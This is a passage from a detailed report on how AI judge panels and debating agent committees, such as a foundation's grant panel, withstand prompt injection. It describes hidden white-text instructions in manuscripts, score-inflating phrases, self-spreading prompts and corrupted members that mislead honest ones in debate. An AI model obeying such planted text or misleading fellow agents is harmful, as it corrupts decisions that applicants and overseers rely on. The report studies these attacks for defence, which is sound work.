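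Under majority rule, the mixed panel is easier to capture than three identical copies of GPT-5. Claude and Gemini protect the panel by outvoting GPT-5 when it alone is swayed, but this happens with at most eight texts. At least 29 texts sway both Claude and Gemini but not GPT-5, and the panel is captured because GPT-5 is outvoted. The weaker members therefore more than cancel the gain from variety.

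Correlation between the models' failures is only part of the problem. Even if the failures were independent, 11.1% of texts would still fool the mixed panel, barely fewer than the 12.7% that fool GPT-5 alone. Replacing Gemini with Llama 4 Maverick, a stronger third member that fell for fewer texts, doesn't solve the problem either. The same calculation then gives 14.9% to 17.5%.

Mixing models helps more under a unanimity rule. Between 8.7% and 10.0% of texts sway all three models, so an attacker drawing texts at random would need 10 to 12 tries on average, compared with eight against three copies of GPT-5. The gain is small compared with the 127 tries needed if the models failed independently. Unanimity also makes a mixed panel easier to sabotage, because one swayed model can block a decision. If texts aimed at blocking worked as well as these do, 36% to 37% of them would succeed against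 the mixed panel, compared with 12.7% against the copies of GPT-5.

The case for mixing is stronger if the foundation doesn't know which model is the most robust. If it chose one of these three models at random for a uniform panel, 21% of texts would succeed against that panel on average, which is worse than the mixed panel's result. The guard model did poorly against a second kind of attack, which is a reason to take that uncertainty seriously.

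All three models are now out of date, and the calculation assumes that copies of a model always agree, which is true only if their answers involve no randomness. It also treats clicking a planted link as equivalent to casting a vote, so the percentages are not estimates for a real grant panel.

### Difficulty, adaptation and disagreement

The models can look more alike than they are because some of the 18 web tasks were much easier to attack than others. On one calendar task, only one wording in 35 worked on each of the three models. Even models with nothing in common would tend to fail together on the easier tasks.

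*Builder, Defender, Breaker* traces this reasoning to Eckhardt and Lee, who used it to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Suppose attacks never work in half of all applications, while in the other half each member is fooled by 20% of texts, independently of the others. Each member is then fooled by 10% of texts overall. Any two members are both fooled by 4% of texts in the vulnerable half, or 2% overall, which is twice the 1% expected if their failures were independent across all applications.

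The advantage of buttons over links doesn't explain the correlation between GPT-5 and Claude. If half of the 630 texts used buttons, the correlation among the button texts alone is still between 0.64 and 0.68. The choice of task and where the text appeared could explain much more of it.

An attacker can choose the easiest opening, so the models failing together still leads to captures even when the reason is that the same openings are easy to exploit in all of them. The reason matters when the foundation decides what to change. If the models fail together because applicants can put text in a particularly persuasive place, removing that place will help more than replacing one of the models.

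A more serious limitation is that nobody adapted the 630 texts to this panel. Korgul and colleagues did adapt texts in a separate test on two tasks, changing at most a fifth of each text so that it mentioned what the agent was doing. On the calendar task, successes across all six models rose from 7 to 39 out of 210. They rose from 1 to 6 out of 35 on Claude and from 1 to 5 on Gemini, but only from 1 to 2 on GPT-5.

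That difference matters under majority rule, because an attacker who needs two votes out of three can ignore the strongest member and target the other two. In a panel of five, the attacker can target the three members that are easiest to sway together. One very robust model therefore adds little protection unless the attacker needs its vote.

The members of a mixed panel can disagree, which is an advantage that counting captures leaves out. Whatever the exact value of *T*, 173 of the 630 texts sway one or two of the three models and split the vote. If the foundation sent every split vote to a grants officer who always spotted the attack, only the texts that sway all three models would succeed, and the mixed panel would be safer than three identical copies of GPT-5. The copies would never split, so no attack on them would reach the officer. How well this review works in practice depends on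 how often the members also disagree about honest applications.

### Attacks built for several models at once

An applicant who knows that the panel is mixed can search from the start for one text that works on all its members. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tests this approach with altered images that steer an agent's choices in an online shop. An attacker can't know which agent will visit the shop, so the researchers optimised one image against three open models from different developers: Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL.

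A single adversarial image worked on all three models, though less well than images made for each model separately. Mixing models made the attack less effective because one image had to work on three different models at once. The image also worked on fine-tuned versions of the three models, so fine-tuning the panel's members would not by itself have restored the protection.

Altered images made for one model rarely work on another, but an attacker with access to every model doesn't need to rely on transfer. Low transfer rates therefore protect the foundation mainly when applicants can't run the panel's models or don't know which ones it uses.

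The program Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used does something similar with text, scoring each candidate by its average effect on all the models still unbroken. It could usually find one text that broke a majority of the six models trained on a shared teacher's answers, but it usually couldn't do this with the original eight models.

Keeping the list of models secret would make both kinds of search harder. The foundation could also draw five models at random from a larger pool for each application, so an attacker would have to prepare for combinations that are never drawn. But the random draw would make little difference against a text that sways most of the pool.

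### Choosing between robustness and variety

Few studies have tested mixed panels directly against uniform ones. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) compares three-member panels that debate answers to mathematics problems. When all the members were honest, mixed panels improved more than uniform ones at their first chance to revise, and they stayed ahead to the end in all three settings. The attacks came from a member working for the attacker rather than from a text that every member reads. The results give good reason to expect a mixed panel to do better on ordinary cases, but they don't show whether it would resist a hostile application.

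*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) examines AI judges under prompt injection and points out that the jury theorem favours larger committees of different models only if each member is right more than half the time. Under the paper's strongest adaptive attack, only the proprietary models met that condition. Even a simple injected command succeeded 60% of the time against one small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If three judges were each that vulnerable and failed independently, an attacker would win a majority 65% of the time, so the committee would be worse than a single judge.

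The foundation should therefore look for robust models first and variety among them second. The beta-binomial model roughly estimates the benefit if the foundation could find two more models as robust as GPT-5 was in the web-agent tests. With a correlation of 0.66 between each pair, 12.1% of texts would defeat a majority of the three models, hardly better than the 12.7% for identical copies. With a correlation of 0.40, 10.6% of texts would do so.

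If only one strong model is available, the foundation could make that model's vote a requirement for funding. Suppose an application needs votes from GPT-5 and at least one of the other two models. This rule can never be easier to beat than GPT-5 alone, because every successful text has to win GPT-5's vote. Between 11.4% and 12.7% of the 630 texts would succeed. However, the weaker models would add little protection, and a rival could block an application by turning only GPT-5 against it.

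The foundation also has more to vary than the supplier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things that AI systems can share:

- training data
- the model they descend from
- training methods and supplier
- tools, instructions and retrieved documents
- the method they use to check something
- the standard they check it against

Changing the supplier deals with the third item and part of the second, but the training data would still overlap and the database would still be shared. A simple program that recalculates the budget checks the application differently from the reviewers, so a persuasive passage can't make it accept a wrong total. Passing this check would have to be a separate requirement for funding, because if the program only had one vote among several, the members swayed by the passage could outvote it.

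## Corrupted members in panels that debate

The capture rates so far apply to panels whose members vote without consulting each other. If members debate first, an attacker may need to sway only one of them, because that member can then argue the attacker's case to the others.

### From one swayed member to a majority

In the most common design, which Du and colleagues published in 2023, each member first answers alone and gives its reasons. Software then shows every member what the others wrote, and each one keeps or changes its answer. All members revise at the same time, so they respond to the previous round's messages. After a set number of rounds, the software takes a majority vote.

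Suppose a hostile passage sways only the budget agent. In a secret ballot, the application loses by four votes to one. In a debate, the budget agent tells the others that the costs are modest and well justified. The passage didn't sway them, but the budget agent can offer reasons that weren't in it. If two of them change their minds, the panel funds the project. A panel can therefore be captured this way even when transfer rates are low, because the passage doesn't have to transfer to any other member.

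The budget agent is now a corrupted member, meaning a panel member that works for the attacker. An attacker could also corrupt a member by tampering with its instructions or by supplying the agent. A hostile passage can sway several members at once, but its wording is fixed when the applicant submits it. Although a corrupted member starts with only one vote, it can answer objections and adapt its arguments.

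Experimenters usually corrupt a member by instructing it to mislead. *Persuasion from Within* (2026), for example, puts one malicious insider in a group of four agents that discuss multiple-choice questions. One of the three honest agents has instructions that make it suggestible, and the other two are neutral.

### Adding an honest or a hostile member

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* measures how honest members change their answers when a panel's make-up changes. Three agents debated for five rounds. The tests used four model families and three sets of questions, covering hard competition mathematics, university-level science and grade-school arithmetic. The researchers gave the corrupted member a plausible wrong answer to each question and told it to defend that answer briefly and without hedging.

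Their main measure is the harmful-revision rate, the share of changed answers that end up wrong, including changes from one wrong answer to another. The table shows how the results for two Llama-3.1-70B members on hard mathematics varied with the third member. The first two columns of figures cover the first revision, and the last covers the end of the debate.

| Third member | Answers changed | Harmful-revision rate | Final accuracy |
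|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 90% | 22% |

The honest outsider made the Llama members much more accurate. The hostile one left the harmful-revision rate almost unchanged, but that rate doesn't capture most of the damage, because the Llama members changed their answers more than three times as often as with another Llama. Harmful changes therefore rose from 11% to 40% of all opportunities to revise, and final accuracy fell by about half.

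Suppose the foundation wants to replace one member of a uniform panel with a different model, which has a probability *q* of being hostile. Write *b* for the harmful-revision rate of the uniform panel, *h* for the rate with an honest newcomer and *a* for the rate with a hostile one. The replacement lowers the expected rate if

(1 − q)h + qa < b.

The break-even probability is therefore

q* = (b − h) / (a − h).

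For the Llama panel this is (89.1 − 35.2) / (90.0 − 35.2), or about 0.98. On these figures the newcomer appears worth adding unless it is almost certainly hostile, but the formula gives a different answer if *b*, *h* and *a* stand for final accuracy.

| Panel and questions | Break-even from harmful revisions | Break-even from final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 0.98 | 0.59 |
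| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Small models, grade-school arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.34 |

The first column gives the published figures. The second is calculated from the accuracies in the same study and is the better guide for a foundation that cares about getting decisions right. By that measure, adding a member with even a 40% chance of being hostile would make a panel of small models worse.

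Neither column measures how hard the panel is to capture. A compromised newcomer could judge 999 applications honestly and argue dishonestly only for the thousandth, the one the attacker wants approved. The newcomer would still improve the panel's average accuracy, and the formula would favour it.

### Does a different model protect the others?

The same study also examines what to do when a panel already has a corrupted member. It measures the flip rate, which is how often at least one honest member ends up wrong on a question that every honest member initially gets right. In the last column of the table, an honest gpt-oss-120b replaces one of the two remaining honest members.

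| Panel and questions | No corrupted member | One corrupted member | Corrupted member and honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The corrupted member ran on the same model as the other members, so it didn't need superior ability to mislead them. On hard mathematics, it made little difference to GPT-4.1's total score. It turned 78 right final answers wrong, but it also turned 78 wrong ones right, partly because it stopped members from abandoning correct answers.

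The fall from 30.8% to 6.1% may overstate the benefit of mixing models, because gpt-oss-120b is itself one of the honest members being scored. If it rarely abandons a right answer, the flip rate could fall simply because it replaced a less reliable Llama. However, the remaining Llama also did better. With gpt-oss-120b present, that Llama ended up wrong on at most 6.1% of the questions, since every such case counts as a flip. Without gpt-oss-120b, at least one of the two Llamas ended up wrong on 30.8%, so their average was at least 15.4%. The remaining Llama's questions were probably somewhat easier, though, because gpt-oss-120b had also got them right at the start.

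It is less clear that variety was the reason, because gpt-oss-120b may have helped by being better at mathematics rather than by coming from another family. The study can't separate the two explanations because it has no panel with a Llama model as strong as gpt-oss-120b, or with a model from another family that is no better than Llama.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested panels that mixed different models and had no corrupted members. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.8% after debating general-knowledge questions. Replacing one copy with the weaker Mistral 7B lowered the score to 43.6%, while replacing one with the stronger GPT-4o-mini raised it to 68.0%. These are small, superseded models, but the results suggest that a foundation shouldn't expect adding a different model to help if that model is weaker.

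The quality of the corrupted member's argument made little difference in the GPT-4.1 tests. The researchers tried a bare wrong answer, a confident assertion, a short rationale and an elaborate false derivation, on 100 questions each. Flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 10.0% and did not rise steadily as the arguments became more elaborate. Members can check mathematics for themselves but may have more trouble checking a claim that a laboratory has a good reputation, so a well-made argument could matter more on a grant panel.

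### Two or three corrupted members

In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to three of the five agents in a debate by instructing them to introduce subtle errors. The agents ran on open models and debated for five rounds. The table shows how often the majority vote was right.

| Corrupted members | Grade-school mathematics | Common misconceptions | Common sense |
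|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| 1 | 54.9% | 58.7% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 41.8% | 45.9% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 23.8% | 29.7% |

These falls don't prove that the corrupted members persuaded anyone. Suppose five independent members are each right 60% of the time, so their majority is right 68% of the time. If one member always votes wrongly, the panel needs three right votes from the other four, which it gets 48% of the time. If two always vote wrongly, it needs all three of the others to be right, which happens 22% of the time. Lost votes alone could therefore cause a larger fall than the one Tang and colleagues measured in mathematics. Their starting score is also oddly low, since a single GPT-4o-mini solved 93% of the problems that Wynn and colleagues drew from the same collection.

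Tang and colleagues also trained agents to avoid contradicting themselves and each other. With three of its five members corrupted, the trained panel still got 56% of the mathematics problems right. Three members who agree on a wrong answer would outvote the other two, so the corrupted members must often have voted correctly or split between different wrong answers. An attacker with full control of them would make them all vote for the same wrong answer.

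*MADBench* (2026) distinguishes the effect of corrupted members' votes from their success in persuading honest members. When three of five members colluded on the same wrong answer, the attack success rate was 28.3%. Honest members who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one at most 3.26% of the time, so the corrupted members won mainly through their own votes. *MADBench* notes that better-prepared arguments and supporting evidence might persuade more members.

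Newer models also seem to hold their positions. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) tested committees of models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, on survey questions. Members kept their initial choice through a complete debate in 92% to 97% of comparisons. They sometimes switched when another member raised a point they had not considered, but new points were rare because all members had the same information.

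This finding suggests a risk in dividing up an application so that a hostile passage reaches fewer members. If only the budget agent sees the budget, the others can't check what it tells them, so a corrupted budget agent can claim to have seen something decisive. A foundation could reduce this risk by making each member quote the passage it relies on and using software to confirm that the quotation appears in the application.

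### Whether debate is worth the risk

Debate exposes the other members to a corrupted member's arguments, so the foundation needs to know whether debate would make the panel more accurate. Wynn and colleagues compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate, for ten combinations of three small models on three kinds of question. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Members were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else agreed with them. Telling them they would be rewarded only for correct answers didn't reduce these harmful changes.

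Extra rounds can help just because members get another chance to revise their answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) controlled for this by comparing debate with members revising their own answers alone. Each panel had ten copies of one model, and the study tested three small models on two sets of difficult questions. Debate scored lower than solitary revision in all six combinations, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for Llama. Debate also processed two to three times as much text. In the worst case, members running on Ministral 3 8B abandoned correct answers to mathematics problems 70% of the time after reading other members' reasoning, compared with 7% for Qwen2.5-7B members on the same problems.

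Showing each member messages from fewer colleagues may not help much. On the mathematics problems, Qwen members adopted the most common answer from the previous round 69% of the time when they saw two colleagues' messages and 73% when they saw nine.

The best case for debate comes from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had agents work out which characters were telling the truth, discussing one character at a time. The panel's accuracy rose from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters and from 3% to 36% on those with eight. GPT-5 broke ties in the final vote, which may have inflated these gains, but tie-breaking can't explain all of them because individual members' accuracy on the four-character puzzles also rose, from 35% to 77%. However, the study didn't compare debate with having agents revise their answers alone, and agents who began in a wrong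 majority usually ended up wrong. The strongest of these agents ended up right 34% of the time and the weakest 4%.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theory of why debate often helps so little. It models each member as having some degree of belief in each answer and treating a colleague's answer as one more piece of evidence. If a member's belief in the right answer matches the average belief among its colleagues, debate may raise or lower that belief but leaves it unchanged on average, which makes the process a martingale. Most of the panel's advantage over a single member then comes from the vote.

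A corrupted member upsets this balance because it influences others and never moves itself. In a simplified version of the model, suppose each of four honest members believes the right answer with probability *p*. In each round they keep a share 1 − *w* of their old belief and take the rest from the average of their four colleagues' answers, one of which is always wrong. Their expected belief after the round is

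(1 − w)p + w × ¾p = p(1 − w/4).

With w = 0.4, belief falls by a tenth of its value each round, so members that start at 80% are at about 52% after four revisions. The accuracy of the Llama members facing a hostile gpt-oss-120b followed a similar course at first, falling from 44% to 34% and then to 24%, but it levelled off at about 22%. In the simplified model it would keep falling towards zero, so real members evidently keep some independent judgement.

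In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) assume instead that a member is right with probability e^(−αN) after reading *N* wrong messages, where α measures how easily it is misled. A corrupted member ensures that there is at least one wrong message per round, so if α is 0.2, an honest member can be right at most 82% of the time, however good the other members are. Tian and colleagues propose having members assess the previous round's messages and discard any that seem wrong before answering again. This protects members only if they can recognise the wrong messages.

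*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes another line of theory, which proves that debate can beat the initial majority under different assumptions from those of these models. For example, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the right answer rises on average if members state how confident they are and the confident ones tend to be right. A corrupted member can exploit this by always claiming to be certain. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each member therefore judges for itself how much confidence a colleague's message deserves.

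### Who passes messages to whom

Some panels restrict which members can talk to each other. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared three arrangements containing agents that made deliberate errors. Accuracy fell by 5.5% when agents reported to a superior, 10.5% when they worked as equals and 23.7% when each passed its work to the next. The paper attributes the smallest drop to the superior seeing several versions of the same answer, which makes one agent's error easier to spot.

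*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found almost the opposite order. When messages between agents were faulty, a flat arrangement completed 53% of its tasks, while a chain and a hierarchy each completed about 3%. In the flat arrangement, evidence had a second route to the agent that needed it. The paper tested communication faults rather than persuasion, but both studies suggest that a panel copes better when an agent can compare independent accounts. A final judge cannot do this if it receives only one summary of the debate.

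An attacker can also write instructions that make an agent pass them on. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, a prompt that copied itself between AI applications. *Prompt Infection* (2024) tested self-spreading prompts on groups of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents could read only part of the group's conversation, ordinary injected instructions rarely affected more than two of them, while self-spreading ones could reach further. However, the self-spreading instructions were about 20% less successful in these groups than in groups where every agent could read the whole conversation.

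*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the spread in decentralised groups as logistic, meaning it starts slowly, speeds up as more agents pass the instructions on, and slows when few uninfected agents remain. If all five agents on a panel read the whole application, self-spreading instructions add little, because the applicant has already reached every agent. They are more dangerous when the foundation divides the application among the agents, since a passage that only the feasibility agent reads could reach the other four through its messages.

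Labelling each message with its origin reduces the spread when combined with other defences, according to the survey. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that adding a warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions also gave fairly general protection. Claude Sonnet and stronger Claude models behaved as if they already had the warning. The researchers could not rule out that a more sophisticated attack would get past it. The warning would also not protect against a corrupted member that simply argues for a wrong conclusion, because its colleagues would be adopting an opinion rather than copying an instruction.

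### What Byzantine fault limits assume

A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including send false messages. As *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts, Lamport and colleagues showed in 1982 that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* such faults. If one member of a group of three is faulty, an honest member that receives conflicting reports from the other two can't tell which of them is faulty. A group of four can tolerate one faulty member, and a group of seven can tolerate two.

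By this count, the five-member grant panel could tolerate one corrupted member. The limit is this low partly because a corrupted member might tell different colleagues different things. If software shows everyone the same messages, that is impossible and an honest majority is enough, so the panel could tolerate two corrupted members. Within either limit, honest members who all start with the same answer also finish with it, whether or not it is correct. If a hostile application has already misled every honest member, even a perfectly reliable protocol will therefore produce a unanimous wrong decision.

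The limits also assume that honest members follow fixed rules and that at most *f* members are ever faulty. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that language models satisfy neither assumption, because their outputs vary and a compromise can spread from agent to agent. Persuasion has the same effect as a spreading compromise, because an honest member that changes its mind still follows the voting procedure but votes as the attacker wants. If one corrupted member in a panel of five persuades two others, the panel can end with three votes for the attacker.

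In experiments, agents have failed to agree even where agreement is theoretically possible. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of agents running on two Qwen3 models could settle on a number when they had no reason to prefer one over another. A single disruptive agent was enough to make success collapse. Entirely honest groups also had more trouble agreeing when told that such agents might be present.

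*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) confirmed that language-model agents can fail to agree even when the group is large enough under the 3*f* + 1 rule. Agreement was restored by a classical filter that makes each agent ignore the most extreme values it receives, provided every agent could communicate with every other. Discarding extreme values can also protect a panel that averages scores. In the earlier example, two members got a weak application funded by giving it ten. Discarding the two highest and two lowest scores would leave one score, a five, which is below the seven the application needed. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) combines scores with a related method, the geometric median, which resists corrupted evaluators as long as most evaluators are honest.

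Software can discard an extreme score more easily than a misleading argument that honest members have already read. The foundation could instead require a majority in favor both before and after the debate. A corrupted member could then no longer win funding for an application by persuading its colleagues, but it could still talk them out of funding a good one. Debate also couldn't rescue a good application that most members had misread at first, unless a grants officer reviewed every case where the two votes differed.

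## Hostile inputs to juries of AI judges

The members of the grant panel are AI judges, meaning language models that assess quality, correctness or safety. Most AI judges assess other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge can score one text, choose the better of two or rank a longer list, which *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise evaluation. A judge can also give a pass or fail, for example on whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

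A jury is a panel of AI judges that run on different base models. The judges usually get the same instructions and always read the same text, which comes from the person or model being judged. An attacker who writes that text reaches every judge without extra effort, so premise 1 of the argument holds by design.

### The case for pooling judges

Single judges have well-known biases, such as preferring long answers or their own. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed averaging the scores of several smaller models from different families. According to *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), these juries matched or beat a single large judge, but Verga and colleagues did not examine what happens when some judges fail badly.

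Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent judgement a jury contains. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation *r* between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes among *k* judges:

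k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. The jury was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the jury by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

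All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A foundation that sent only split votes to a grants officer would have missed all 29 errors. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so the error rate should be lower on clearer cases.

### How well attacks work on single judges

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested four kinds of prompt injection on five judges. The simplest was a plain command to give a high score, and the most elaborate used a program to search for effective wording. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of judge, task and attack across four tasks, so each success rate for a judge is based on 200 attempts. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a choice between two answers.

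The search-based attack succeeded in 73.8% of attempts on Gemma 3 4B, the highest rate in the study, and 42.9% on Claude 3 Opus. These rates seem to combine attempts in which attackers could write only the text being judged, as a grant applicant can, with attempts in which they could tamper with the judge's instructions. The attack succeeded 53.2% of the time on average in the first case and 68.5% in the second. Newer models have since replaced all five judges.

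Maloyan and Namiot describe transfer between different architectures as high, at 50.5% to 62.6% depending on the attack. That range covers only the three open models, two of which are Gemma models. Transfer from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus was lower, at 22.4% to 35.2%.

Even the higher range is weak evidence that the judges share weaknesses. The plain command succeeded on the open judges 61.4% of the time on average, and its transfer rate between them was 62.6%. If the transfer tests used only attacks that had already worked on one judge, as the paper's method describes, those attacks were barely more likely than average to work on another, which would mean the judges failed nearly independently. However, the plain command's transfer rate from the two stronger judges to the open ones was only 45.3%. It would be odd if attacks that worked on strong judges were less likely than average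 to work on weak ones, so these rates are a poor basis for estimating how often judges fail together.

Al Masoud and colleagues describe clearer cases of one text swaying several judges. Raina and colleagues (2024) used a small open model to find phrases as short as four words that made larger models, including GPT-3.5, inflate their scores for almost any text. Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied pass-or-fail judges that check answers during training. Submissions containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase passed in some cases 80% of the time or more, even with strong commercial models as judges. Attackers need no skill or access to the jury to try such inputs.

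Raina and colleagues also found that pairwise judging was much harder to attack than scoring. One likely reason is that a phrase such as "this text deserves full marks" works anywhere in a text that is scored alone, while a judge comparing two texts has to decide which one the phrase supports. A foundation with a fixed budget could therefore have its panel compare applications instead of scoring each one.

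### How a committee of judges did

Maloyan and Namiot also tested committees of judges that ran on different models and decided by majority, or by the median when they gave scores. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Committee | Plain command | Search-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Five different models | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| Seven different models | 12.4% | 19.3% |

They also report that mixed committees resisted attacks better than single-architecture committees, which is direct evidence for mixing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* gives an attack success rate of 39.4% against a committee of three. Its other figures match theirs, so it seems to report the same experiment rather than a replication. Al Masoud and colleagues also cite the result and call committees the strongest defence the study identified. The case for juries as a defence against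 prompt injection thus relies heavily on one experiment.

The committee results also look better than voting alone can explain. The plain command is useful for checking this because it doesn't have to be tailored to each judge. It succeeded against the five named judges in 57.5%, 66.7%, 60.1%, 32.4% and 29.8% of attempts, and its reported success rate against the committee is 18.7%. If the judges failed independently, the command would sway at least three of the five 49% of the time. That figure would be higher, up to 57.5%, if the same prompts tended to sway all of them.

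The committee may have had different members, since it had seven and the paper names only five judge models. Or the committee's rate may count only changed verdicts, while the individual rates also include shifts of two points. The plain command changed the five judges' verdicts in 41.2%, 29.1%, 43.2%, 18.5% and 16.9% of cases. If these are shares of all attempts and the judges failed independently, a majority would change its verdict 15% of the time, which is close to the reported 18.7%. Much of the committee's apparent protection could then come from a stricter definition of a successful attack.

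### The judges' instructions as a shared weakness

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a test system with 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models ranging from small open judges to GPT-5. The tests gave the judges deliberately poor answers and measured whether an attack improved the verdict. The most effective attack combined several simple tricks. On translations, it succeeded 94.6% of the time when judges gave scores and 51.1% when they chose between the poor answer and a good one.

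Attacks on GPT-5's scoring succeeded 82.8% of the time, but the average shift was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one point out of ten. An attack counted as successful if the judge's score rose by any amount relative to a separate measure of the text's quality, so it could succeed without raising the score if the added text lowered the measured quality.

The judges' instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Citing an earlier version of the study, Al Masoud and colleagues say that changing the instruction template alone can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Some individual results differ by more than that. The table shows how often one attack kept four small judges from choosing the better of two translations, under three widely used templates.

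| Judge | Vanilla template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0% | 73.3% |

No template was best for every judge. If Qwen, Mistral and Llama formed a jury and failed independently, the attack would win a majority 50% of the time with the Google Vertex template for all three, and 2% of the time with the safest template for each. A foundation that gives every member the same instructions may therefore lose much of the benefit of mixing models.

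Choosing templates this way works only against attacks that the foundation has tested. The Vanilla template made Qwen safest against this attack but most vulnerable to another, which succeeded 15.8% of the time. Li and colleagues had a program assemble a new template from parts of existing ones. Although they tuned it on only one judge, one attack and one language pair, Mistral's average failure rate over three attacks was 17.5% with the new template, compared with 61.7% with Arena-Hard.

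Someone who can edit a template shared by several judges can attack them all at once. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Ding and colleagues (2026) made small changes to judging criteria that reduced accuracy by up to 27.9% on a targeted kind of case but left accuracy on standard tests intact. The changes had similar effects on three models. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria above the originals, so a foundation that read the altered criteria might not notice the tampering.

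Li and colleagues also tested a commercial service, Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge, and its Plus version. Standard attacks barely changed the scores, and a program that adapted its attack to the scores it received had no stable effect. When they added irrelevant text to the adapted answer, one version's overall score for the same flawed answer ranged from about 4 to 8 out of ten, and the other's from about 1 to 8. They tested only one answer, so the result shows that such a failure can happen but not how often it does.

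### Hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts

In June 2025, several papers on the preprint server arXiv were found to contain hidden instructions clearly meant to influence an AI reviewer, according to *Publish to Perish* (2025). One of the instructions was in white text at the end of the paper. A human reader would see a blank space, but software that extracts the text would pass the instruction to the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* of submissions that used the same trick.

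The discovery showed that some authors had tried to manipulate AI reviews, but not that any hidden instruction had changed a decision. *Publish to Perish* added one of these instructions to papers and asked GPT-4o for reviews, repeating the test five times. The reviews mentioned weaknesses even though the instruction said not to. They were very positive, but were just as positive without the hidden text.

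Conferences may have AI reviewers without having chosen to use them. Most venues forbid reviewers to paste in a review written by a language model, as *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) points out, but many reviewers use one anyway. Several reviewers who privately consult the same few models would form a jury that the editor doesn't know about. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) responded in its 2026 policy by classifying hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. This makes an attack riskier, because the evidence stays in the file under the author's name.

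Later experiments found larger effects. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* compared AI reviews with human ones and found that even simple hidden instructions pose a high risk of manipulation. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reports that such instructions can push acceptance scores to nearly 100% in susceptible models. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) covers the most models, testing 15 strategies on 13 models with 200 papers. It treats a change from rejection to acceptance as much more serious than a slightly higher score, which is also the right priority for a grant panel.

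The most relevant test for a jury is in *ChatGPT* (2025), which gave the same manipulated manuscripts to ChatGPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini Pro. It reports raised scores from all three, with most ratings from ChatGPT and Gemini between 6 and 8. The GPT-4o test is a reason for caution about these ratings, since an AI reviewer may rate a paper highly even without hidden text. The jury's vulnerability depends on how much each reviewer's rating rises when the text is added, and whether the same manuscripts gain with all three.

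The wording of the request may offer some protection. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. The test was informal, but it fits the earlier evidence for assigning one panel member to look for reasons to reject.

### Whether a median limits the damage

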